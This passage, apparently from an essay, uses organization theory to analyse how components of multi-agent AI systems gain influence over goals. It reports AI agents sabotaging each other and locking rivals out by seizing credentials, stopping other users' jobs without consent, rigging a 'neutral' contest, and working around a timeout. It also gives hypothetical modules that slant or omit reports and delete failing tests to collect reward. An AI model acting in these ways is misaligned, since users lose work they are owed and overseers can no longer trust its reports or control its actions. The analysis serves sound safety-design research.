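Both principals can accept this arrangement in advance because each expects their own share to grow. A expects A's share after one event to be 0.80 with probability 0.8 and 0.20 otherwise, an average of 0.68. B expects the same average for B's share. If they had the same beliefs, they would agree on the probability of every observation, and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

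*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, notes that the formula looks like Bayesian updating but has a different meaning. A's weight of 0.94 is a priority and doesn't indicate whether A's aims are better than B's. The prediction also doesn't have to concern anything useful. For example, the colour of the cake matters to the robot only because Alice and Bob disagreed about it.

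The theorem describes the terms of an agreement that the principals make before the observations arrive, so it doesn't show that a well-informed component will take control of a system. If the principals never made an agreement, or chose a policy that is not Pareto optimal, accurate predictions need not increase any principal's weight. In the stock-ordering system, an arbiter with fixed weights would keep using them however accurate the forecaster proved to be. Critch and Russell also leave open whether a principal that has lost most of its weight will keep to the agreement, and they do not model principals that can still intervene after the agent starts.

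Engineers could accidentally give a module's objective more influence because its forecasts are accurate. Suppose several modules score possible purchases, each combining its forecast with its own objective, and the arbiter gives more weight to modules whose past forecasts were accurate. This may improve the system's forecasts, but it also makes the accurate modules' objectives count for more. To avoid that, the arbiter could collect forecasts and objectives separately and use a module's record to weight only its forecasts.

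### Formal and real authority

A component with no agreed influence over a decision can still determine it if the component above it lacks the information to choose differently. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior has the right to choose one of several projects. A subordinate investigates the projects and makes a recommendation, and the superior may also investigate.

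Each of them learns either everything about the projects or nothing. Write E for the probability that the superior becomes informed and e for the probability that the subordinate does. There are three possible results:

- The superior is informed and picks its own favourite project. This happens with probability E.
- Only the subordinate is informed, and the superior approves the subordinate's favourite. This happens with probability (1 − E)e.
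- Neither is informed, and they do nothing, because some projects are bad enough to make a blind choice too risky.

Suppose the orchestrator in the stock-ordering system has the final say on suppliers but has time to study them properly for only 30% of purchases, while the retrieval module finds the relevant facts 80% of the time. The orchestrator's preference decides the supplier in 30% of cases, and the module's preference does so in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. In the other 14%, the system buys nothing. If a heavier workload leaves the orchestrator time to study suppliers properly for only 10% of purchases, the module's preference decides 72% of cases, although nobody has changed the module's permissions.

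The superior approves the recommendation because the subordinate's preferred project is, on average, better for the superior than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole use α for the fraction of the superior's best possible payoff that it can expect from that project, and they assume α is above zero. If α is 0.5, an orchestrator that approves the module's choice can expect half of its best possible payoff. If the module's choice were harmful on average by the orchestrator's standards, an uninformed orchestrator would do better to refuse it.

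Even an uninformed superior may have some control. In one variation of the model, some projects would harm the superior, and the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can check. The superior can then refuse to approve any project until the subordinate shows that it isn't harmful. By analogy, an orchestrator that can't compare all suppliers could still require a copy of the contract clause that covers safety.

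The model also explains when a subordinate would withhold information. Suppose the subordinate can tell the superior something that makes the projects easier to investigate. The subordinate gets only a fraction β of its best payoff if the superior becomes informed, but gets the full payoff with probability e if the superior stays uninformed. It therefore gains from helping only if β is greater than e. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.8, it does better to withhold the information.

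These results come from a theory of people who pursue their own interests. In that theory, a subordinate also works harder when the superior interferes less, but a retrieval module will normally run the same search whether or not anyone reviews the result. Training could create similar incentives, however. If developers rewarded the module whenever the orchestrator accepted its recommendation, withholding facts that count against that recommendation could raise its reward. Rewarding the module only for the accuracy and completeness of its results would remove that incentive.

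### Changing a choice without changing a goal

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate gains real authority because it recommends what it prefers. An expert that reports everything it knows, whatever it prefers, has a different effect. Suppose the orchestrator wants to maximize expected profit and has to choose between a large and a small order of ice cream:

| Order | Profit in hot weather | Profit in cool weather |
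|---|---|---|
| Large | $9,000 | −$3,000 |
| Small | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If p is the probability of hot weather, the large order has an expected profit of 12,000p − 3,000 dollars, so it is better than the small order when p is above 0.5. A forecast of 30% leads to a small order and a forecast of 70% to a large one. The forecaster determines the choice, but the system has the same goal in both cases.

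Now suppose that the forecaster's objective is to avoid waste. It estimates a 70% chance of hot weather but reports 40%, so the orchestrator places the small order and gives up $2,400 in expected profit. The forecaster has no right to decide the order, but its report has changed the system's revealed goals. An observer who knew the true probability would conclude that the system's goals included avoiding waste as well as making a profit. To explain the choice, the observer would have to assume that the system treated each spoiled order as costing at least $8,000 more than it does, since a 30% chance of losing another $8,000 offsets the $2,400.

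A swap test, in which an experimenter changes the forecaster's objective from profit to avoiding waste, would separate these cases. If the forecaster's reports stayed at 70%, it would have no goal influence over the order, however much the system depended on it. If the reports fell to 40%, the forecaster would have a great deal of goal influence.

The orchestrator may be able to undo a consistent distortion in a forecaster's reports. If hot weather follows 70% of the forecasts that give it a 40% chance, the orchestrator can learn this from past records and correct the next forecast. Cyert and March expected managers to treat slanted reports from departments in much the same way. The correction fails if the forecaster distorts its reports only on rare, important occasions, because there are too few cases to compare.

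Omissions are harder to detect. A retrieval module might return five genuine contracts out of forty and leave out the cheapest supplier each time. Every statement in its report would be true, and no later event would expose the missing contract. To detect the omission, the orchestrator would need another way to search the archive, such as a second retrieval module with a different objective, or an occasional search of its own to compare with the module's results.

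## Components that control resources

Besides information, components need computing time, tools and access. Pfeffer and Salancik argue that units gain power by supplying what an organization needs, so a component that controls the budget might shift the system toward its own objective. Researchers have found that money and influence go together in universities and households, but it is not certain which causes which.

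### Departments that bring in money

In 1974, Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer tested their theory on 29 departments of the University of Illinois. They measured a department's power by asking department heads to rate it and by counting its seats on important university committees. Of the possible sources of power, outside grants and contracts correlated most strongly with it, followed closely by national reputation and the size of the graduate programme.

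More powerful departments also received a larger share of the university's budget, even after Pfeffer and Salancik accounted for teaching load, national rank and number of staff. Power mattered most for graduate fellowships, which were scarce and which departments badly needed. It made no difference to summer fellowships for staff, which were less scarce and less important.

The main objection is that the grants were not assigned at random. A powerful department can get the posts and equipment that win grants, or famous researchers can attract both grants and committee seats. Department heads may also have rated a department powerful because they knew it had a large budget. A bigger budget share is also only one sense in which a university's goals can move toward a department's.

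*University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) found that coalitions had the most visible effect on a university's budget when resources were relatively scarce. The same should be true of software. If three workers need 100,000 tokens in total, it hardly matters which component allocates them when the system has 150,000, but when it has only 60,000, that component determines which work gets done.

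### A benefit that changed hands

A change in the law can give better evidence, because the people it affects didn't choose it. In the late 1970s, the British government moved a substantial child allowance from fathers to mothers. If couples pooled their income, only the total would affect what they bought, so moving part of it from one partner to the other would not change their spending. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) tested this with a national survey of household spending and found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing when the allowance moved. In the collective household model, such a change shifts the partners' weights.

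The reform reached all families with children at about the same time, so the original study had no control group, and something else could have changed what people spent on clothes. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Hotchkiss, 2005) added childless couples, who received no child benefit, and found that their relative spending on women's clothing had risen too. Hotchkiss could rule out neither pooling nor bargaining. Ward-Batts later studied a wider range of goods and did not find similar shifts among childless couples, so the evidence from the control group is disputed.

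A later reform allowed a cleaner comparison. In 2003, the government began to pay child-related tax credits to the children's main carer instead of adding them to the main earner's wages. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, compared low-income couples, whom the reform affected most, with middle-income couples. Just before the reform, the average award was about £81 a week, a large sum for the couples who received it, whose main earner earned about £201.

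Fisher found modest effects: spending on toys and musical instruments rose, and spending on gambling fell. The strongest effects were on goods the whole family shares, with more spent on the home and less on holidays. This supports the view that the recipient matters, provided spending by low- and middle-income families would otherwise have changed in the same way. It doesn't show that the children were better off overall.

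Engineers can't assume that a token budget labelled "safety" will serve safety. They would have to know which component spends it and what that component's objective is. Similarly, *Who benefits from child benefit?* reports that British families appeared to spend the benefit disproportionately on goods for adults.

### Owning a resource and being allotted one

The main resources in a composite AI system are:

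| Resource | What it allows | Who usually controls the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Running more agents, or running them for longer | The operator or the orchestrator |
| Tokens | Reading and writing more text | The holder of the account, or the orchestrator |
| Context space | Considering more material at once | The component that writes the prompt |
| Tools | Searching, editing files, running programs | The developer |
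| Credentials | Entering accounts and machines | The administrator |

Other agents' effort can be a resource too. In an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents, one agent became a key coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A component owns a resource if no other component can take it away. Most workers have only an allotment, which an orchestrator can withdraw. For example, an orchestrator might give a worker 20,000 tokens to write tests, then withdraw the remainder when the worker starts rewriting the documentation instead. This control depends on how often the orchestrator monitors the worker. If it checks only after every 5,000 tokens, the worker can use up to 5,000 on its own aim before the orchestrator stops it.

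The Illinois departments were in a stronger position because their grants came from outside the university. The nearest equivalent in software is an agent that works for a separate user and draws on that user's account. An orchestrator can refuse to work with such an agent but can't reassign its tokens.

An engineer could adapt the child benefit test by moving tokens from one component to another while keeping the total fixed. If the system's choices changed, the split would matter, but goals might not be the cause, because a reviewer with more tokens may also find more errors. To isolate the effect of goals, the engineer would need to swap the reviewer's objective under each split. If the swap changed the share of safe choices by 0.1 when the reviewer had a tenth of the tokens, and by 0.3 when it had half, the larger share of tokens would have tripled the reviewer's goal influence.

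### Modules that pay for the right to act

In some designs, modules own money and spend it on control. The computer scientist Eric Baum built one in the 1990s, the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It learned to solve block-stacking puzzles with a population of simple modules that traded the right to act:

1. Each module examines the current situation and makes a bid.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the module that acted last and takes over.
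3. It acts, and keeps any reward that its action earns from outside the system.
4. The system holds another auction, and the module receives the next winner's bid.
5. Modules that lose their money disappear, while wealthy ones produce altered copies of themselves.

Suppose a system of this kind repairs programs and receives 10 units when no test fails. A diagnosing module pays 7 to start and finds the fault. A repair module then pays the diagnosing module 9, fixes the program and collects the 10. The diagnosing module gains 2 and the repair module gains 1. The payment of 9 only moves money between them, so all the new money in the economy comes from the reward.

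A newly added module that deletes failing tests would also collect 10. It needs no diagnosis, so it can bid 8 at the start and still gain 2. The deleting module will win and accumulate money because it can profitably bid almost 10, while the diagnosing module can't profitably bid more than the 9 it expects from the repair module. But if the engineer changes the reward to require the original tests to pass, each deletion loses 8. A deleting module with savings of 40 could keep acting for five more turns, then go bankrupt.

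Wealth gives a module influence in the short run, but the source of the reward determines which modules stay wealthy. A module can pursue its own aim only while it can afford to. If the repair module preferred long programs, and writing them reduced its reward from 10 to 9.5, it would still profit at a price of 9. An equally skilled rival without that preference could then bid 9.6 and replace it, but without such a rival the preference could survive indefinitely.

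In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Michael Chang and colleagues gave this idea a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. Their auction charges the winner the highest bid made by anyone else. Let rᵢ be the reward that module i's action earns in situation s, let s′ be the next situation, and let b(s′) be the winning bid there. With a discount factor γ, the right to act is worth

vᵢ = rᵢ + γ b(s′)

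to module i. If the highest competing bid is p, winning brings a profit of vᵢ − p, whatever module i itself bid. The module wants to win when vᵢ is greater than p and to lose when it is smaller, and bidding exactly vᵢ achieves both. Each module also has a twin with the same abilities, which keeps the price close to the winner's value.

If every module bids its value, the winning bid satisfies

b(s) = maxᵢ [rᵢ + γ b(s′)].

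This is the equation for a single agent maximizing the total reward. Chang and colleagues proved that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, so no module can gain by changing only its own bids. The theorem doesn't guarantee that modules will learn to bid this way. But at this equilibrium, self-interested modules serve whatever goal the reward measures, so whoever writes the reward function can redirect the whole system by changing it, despite owning nothing in the economy.

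### Agents that share a budget

Most current agents share resources without a market. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had no other means of coordinating flooded a shared job queue with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied sharing in more detail. Unlike teams with one shared task, each agent in their main experiment worked for a different user. Between 4 and 16 simulated researchers had jobs to run overnight on a common token budget, which was too small for all of them. In one case, four researchers needed 288 million tokens and had 100 million. Each researcher described only their own jobs' deadlines and the consequences of missing them. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the most valuable set that the budget allowed:

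| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves every user | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages between them | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams often did little with the budget. As teams with messaging grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Any agent could stop or shrink another user's jobs, so no user's allotment was secure. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models did this without consent about four to seven times per run on average, Sonnet 5 about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 never. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a single score for the group can hide which users' jobs received the budget.

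Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In the other, every agent could still do so, but the users told their agents to follow the lead's decisions. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points across all the variants. When the instructions also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone.

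Exclusive control of the budget was therefore unnecessary, at least when the other agents had instructions to cooperate. The comparison with the single agent also can't separate the effect of the lead's position from that of its instructions. Every lead was told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to start from equal shares, while the single agent's request ended "Do your best for everyone".

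A second experiment separates leadership from priorities more clearly. Four agents each had to fix a program and merge the change before a release deadline, but they shared the machines that test changes. In the hardest scenario, the changes needed 130 minutes on a single machine that was available for 105. The best plan was to merge three and drop the fourth. The scores give the value merged as a share of that plan:

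| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| One agent serves every user | 79% | 79% |
| Team with a lead but no further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the release manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order and told to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a lead, the order and the last change dropped | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance made the results worse, and telling teams the release manager's ranking helped even when they had no lead. Each result for teams that knew the ranking comes from only four or five runs, so the differences between those rows are uncertain. Still, the ranking affected the outcome more than having a lead did, although the release manager controlled neither the machine nor the agents.

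Control of the payment had little effect in a third experiment, in which personal assistants arranged group food orders and bookings. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had ignored the request, with and without changes. When only a lead could complete the purchase, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 47% of the time, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. When the software blocked the purchase until the buyer had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%. The sole buyer controlled the payment but often completed the purchase before the relevant message had entered its context.

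None of these experiments gave the lead an aim that conflicted with the group's. They show that a lead with clear priorities can make a shared budget more productive, but they don't show whether a lead with an unusual objective would impose it. Researchers could test this by telling some leads to maximize total value and others to give every user an equal result, under both the exclusive arrangement, where only the lead can change jobs, and the advisory one. If changing the objective altered the allocation more under the exclusive arrangement, control of the budget would have added to the lead's goal influence.

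### Agents that can lock each other out

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents' goals did conflict. Three copies of the same model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models, for up to four hours per run.

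All the models soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage each other's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by removing the others' access to the machine. The agents were copies of the same model with different assignments, so a difference in model capability can't explain why one of them won. The agent that took the credentials could keep its own version in place, as premise 3 of the argument from organization theory would predict.

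The ability to take control didn't always determine the result, since the same credentials led to different outcomes depending on how the model tended to treat its rivals. Some agents gave up, and others recognized that their instructions conflicted, agreed to a truce and asked a human to intervene. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access.

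In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In the example Anthropic describes, the other two agents accepted defeat and handed over the program, abandoning their users' instructions. The Rust agent got its way without taking away anyone's access, because the others had agreed to a test it had helped to choose.

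## How limits on action reduce a component's influence

The fourth premise of the argument from organization theory is that a component's discretion, the range of actions open to it, limits how far it can move the system's goals, even when it controls information, resources or the final choice. Management researchers have looked for the same effect in chief executives.

### Discretion in firms

Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the concept of managerial discretion in 1987, defining it as a manager's latitude of action. They wanted to reconcile theories in which managers shape a firm with theories in which inertia and outside pressure do, so they argued that managers matter to the extent that they have discretion. Discretion comes from the environment, the organization and the manager.

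*Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) gives examples of what increases or limits managers' options. In the environment, a growing market with varied products increases them, while regulation and powerful customers or suppliers limit them. Within the organization, spare cash increases options, while expensive factories, settled routines and insiders who benefit from the status quo limit them. Managers also differ in how well they tolerate ambiguity and whether they believe they control events, which affects how many courses of action they can think of.

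*Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?* (Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues, 2024) explains that managers can take an action only if they are aware of it and powerful parties either accept it or cannot block it. A chief executive who never thinks of selling a division is no more likely to sell it than one whose board forbids the sale.

Craig Crossland and Hambrick tested whether chief executives matter more where they have more discretion. They used the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in firms' performance that coincides with who is in charge, after accounting for the year, the industry and the company. Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared three countries and found a larger effect in the United States than in Germany or Japan. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) give the figures for return on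 assets in the American sample:

| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 13% |
| Company | 19% |
| Industry | 12% |
| Year | 4% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

The follow-up, *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011), covered 15 countries and used experts' ratings of how much discretion each one allows CEOs. CEO effects were larger in countries with higher ratings, and again far larger in the United States than in Japan.

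Luck alone can make chief executives appear to influence profits. Suppose a firm's profits vary at random from year to year, and five chief executives serve four years each. On average, differences between their average profits will account for (5 − 1)/(20 − 1), or 21%, of the variation. Fitza (2014) raised this objection in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects* and estimated that chance could explain up to 13.8 of the 18.8 percentage points that the usual method credited to chief executives, leaving perhaps 5.

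Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied with multilevel modelling, which is designed for nested data, such as yearly results grouped by chief executive and firm. They estimated a CEO effect of about 22% in real data and 0.1% in simulated data. The 15-country study had used the same method. But Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, argued that the problem remains even with better methods if the assumptions about chance are more realistic. For example, a lucky contract might raise profits for several years, which would look much like the work of a good manager.

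This dispute makes the size of the CEO effect uncertain, but it weakens the comparison between countries less. Chance would inflate the estimates in every country, so it could explain the differences between countries only if it inflated the estimates more where discretion was high, perhaps because chief executives there served shorter terms. In the example above, chance alone would account for 47% of the variation if ten chief executives served two years each. The countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that discretion caused the larger effects.

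Comparisons over time avoid some of these differences. Kleindienst and colleagues expected the 2007–2009 financial crisis to reduce chief executives' discretion, since firms had less spare cash and creditors monitored them more closely. In more than 23,000 yearly observations of American firms, the CEO effect on accounting measures of performance fell during the crisis and then recovered, while the effect on a stock-market measure rose and then fell back. Chinese firms had a similar pattern. Whether the crisis reduced chief executives' influence therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

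None of these results is directly about goals, because a chief executive can change profits through skill as well as through different aims. Studies of decisions give more direct evidence of goals. Wangrow and colleagues describe a 2012 study of new chief executives whose predecessors stayed on as chair of the board. These successors sold fewer businesses, moved fewer resources and replaced fewer top managers, and such changes became more common in the first year after the predecessor left.

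### The set of permitted actions

For a composite AI system, one part of premise 4 follows from logic alone. Let F be the set of actions open to a component, and let y(a) be the outcome of action a, measured as a number. Changing the component's objective can't move the outcome by more than

max y(a) − min y(a),

where both the maximum and the minimum run over the actions in F. Removing actions from F can reduce this difference or leave it the same, but never increase it.

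The costs in the sepsis task show how much a limit can matter. Suppose a perfect classifier identifies the 28 of 100 patients who have sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so an average budget of $1,000 per patient is enough to treat 14. The system therefore treats 14 of the patients with sepsis if the dominant component puts the budget first, and all 28, at an average cost of $1,480 per patient, if it puts safety first.

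Now suppose a rule requires the system to catch at least 90% of cases, which means at least 26 of the 28. A component that puts the budget first will stop at 26, at an average cost of $1,410, and one that puts safety first will still treat 28. The same change of priorities now affects two people instead of 14.

The rule limits how many cases the system misses, but not which ones. There are 378 ways to choose two patients out of 28, and a component that valued younger patients more could always leave out the two oldest. A limit on one outcome may therefore leave a component's influence over another unchanged.

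A limit can even increase the influence that a swap test would measure. Suppose a coding system can release a program today, tomorrow after a quick test, or next month after a full audit. A component that favours speed and one that favours safety might both choose tomorrow. If a rule removes that option, the component that favours speed might release the program today and the one that favours safety might wait a month. The greatest possible difference in release date is the same as before, but the actual difference between these two objectives has risen from zero to a month.

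Limits can also conflict. If the $1,000 budget and the 90% rule were both absolute, no treatment plan would satisfy both, and whichever component decided which rule to break would control the result. Other limits only penalize an action, so a large enough reward can outweigh them. The penalty β limits a reward model's influence in this way during training.

### Limits on orchestrators and workers

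The three sources of managerial discretion have rough counterparts in a composite AI system. The task and the operator's rules correspond to the environment, the software that connects the components to the organization, and a model's abilities and training to the manager's own characteristics. Engineers impose most limits in one of five ways:

| Limit | Example | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An agent can read files but has no editing tool | Orchestrators or workers, depending on the settings |
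| Output format | A program must answer "treat" or "discharge" | Whichever component writes the output, often a worker |
| Subtask specification | A coder must build one module out of eight | Workers |
| Rules in a training document | A model learns to refuse certain requests | Every component that uses the model |
| Step and time limits | The software stops a run after a set number of rounds | Orchestrators and workers |

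Permissions can restrict an orchestrator more than its workers. In the sepsis teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, only the coders had editing tools. However, all the agents could run shell commands, which can normally change files too. Unless the software prevented this, the manager could do more than its list of tools suggests. An engineer has to check everything a component can bring about, as with the permission modes of coding agents.

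An output format can make a goal impossible to reach even when every component shares it. In the news task, the program had to recommend 50 articles, but only 45 of the articles were true. Even a perfect program therefore had to recommend five false ones, a misinformation rate of 10%. The agents' stated target was 5% or less, and no change in their priorities could have achieved it.

A worker must stay within both the developer's limits and the subtask specification the orchestrator writes for it, while the orchestrator must follow only the developer's limits. The orchestrator therefore has some control over its workers' discretion even when they all have the same permissions.

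Rules in a training document apply more widely than a missing permission, since they affect every copy of a model, whatever its role. They are also less reliable, because training can make an action unlikely while leaving it possible. Anthropic trained all the Claude agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments to follow its constitution, yet teams often departed from it more than single agents did.

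When they reach a limit on steps, an orchestrator can't revise its plan and a worker can't finish or test its piece. Agents can sometimes work around limits on action. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a set of programming tasks for AI agents, tested one program that stops any command after 30 seconds. Agents using it ran longer jobs in the background and waited for them, so the limit changed how they worked more than what they could do.

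### How much the model and the scaffold explain

A model's scaffold, or harness, is the software around it, including its prompts, tools and limits. If scaffolds restrict models tightly, changing the scaffold should alter a system's behaviour a lot, and changing the model should alter it less. To separate the two effects, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends running at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks and stopping rules.

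*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 published runs of coding agents. The model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 models had run in only one scaffold, and 39 scaffolds had run only one model, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. In the subset of runs where every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found a similar weakness in its own data, where most scaffolds appeared in only one benchmark.

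The pairing of model and scaffold can still matter in individual cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of the problems with one company's scaffold, its best result. But GPT-4o solved only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* used a more balanced design, running three models in each of three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model and scaffold percentages are much smaller than those in *Model or Scaffold?* because they are shares of the variation in single attempts, whose results depend heavily on task difficulty. In both studies, though, the model mattered several times as much as the scaffold. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

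*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found larger effects in a smaller test on customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points. Each combination was tested on 15 tasks, so the difference is four tasks, and chance alone could shift a result by about two tasks.

All these studies measure performance, not which outcome an agent favoured when two goals conflicted.

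Shen and colleagues offer closer evidence about goals, because their scores record trade-offs between business and ethics. They compared two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, each as a single agent and as a team. One can average the effect of each change over both settings of the other, as in a swap test. Their regression results then imply these increases in the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

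| Task | Newer model instead of older | Single agent instead of team |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| News recommender | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Here the arrangement of the agents had nearly as much effect as the model in two of the three tasks, and most of the arrangement's effect in those two came from the older model.

This comparison covers only two models from one developer, and they differ in ability as well as in what they favour. Dividing work among a team also has effects other than limiting what each agent can do. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of discretion alone, but they are a reason not to assume that scaffolds affect goals as little as they affect success at coding.

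### Who gains from a limit

One objection to premise 4 is that a limit doesn't remove influence from the system but hands it to whoever wrote the limit, often the designer. The 90% rule in the sepsis example supports this. Suppose the designer can either write the rule or leave it out. The number of cases caught is then:

| The component's priority | No rule | 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 14 | 26 |
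| Safety | 28 | 28 |

The rule saves 12 people if the component puts the budget first and makes no difference if it puts safety first. On average across the combinations of rule and priority, the designer's choice about the rule changes the outcome by 6 people and the component's priority changes it by 8. Once the rule is in place, however, the component's priority can change the outcome by only 2 people.

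The objection is right that the system's revealed goals now depend partly on the designer. This is compatible with premise 4, which concerns only how much the limited component can change those goals. But anyone who wants to know whose aims a system serves has to examine the rules as well as the models, and find out who can change those rules. For example, if an orchestrator writes the workers' specifications, narrowing them increases the orchestrator's influence, not the designer's.

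Limits also do not always produce the intended result. Wangrow and colleagues summarize a study of airlines, which found that regulation restricted how managers could organize their routes and pushed them into offering costly meals and other amenities. Managers chose more efficient strategies when the regulations ended.

Some limits on action are unintended, so their effects don't show that a designer wanted them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of a program from the one the grading software used. Thirteen attempts failed because an agent had rebuilt part of the code with the wrong version.

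### Goals that no worker can protect

Narrow limits can also prevent workers from protecting a goal that nobody assigned to them. Suppose one coder writes a module that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 10, and another writes a module that treats everyone who scores above 7. If many patients with sepsis score 6, the system will send them home. The first coder may never learn the threshold, and the second may never learn which patients score below it. Both can complete their assigned work correctly, and neither has a reason to test the modules together.

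Shen and colleagues found this pattern in their transcripts. When a manager divided up a task, the workers tended to drop any constraint that the manager left out of their instructions. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their work without considering them. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational keywords or unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model, almost always without such safeguards.

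A component may not object even when it has permission to. In one run, a coder devised a ranking method that maximized misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder had already written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. In terms of Kleindienst and colleagues' two tests, the second coder could have rejected the proposal, but may not have considered that part of its job.

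Giving every worker more freedom is not an obvious remedy. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow specifications closely, and that agents acting outside their assigned scope can cause other harm. In their experiments, a single safety lead with authority over all the files did better than making every coder responsible for safety.

That solution has a drawback, as we would expect from premise 4. The discretion that lets the safety lead protect a neglected goal also gives the lead's own objective more influence over the system. For example, a worker that can change any file to protect patients could also change them to save money if instructed differently.
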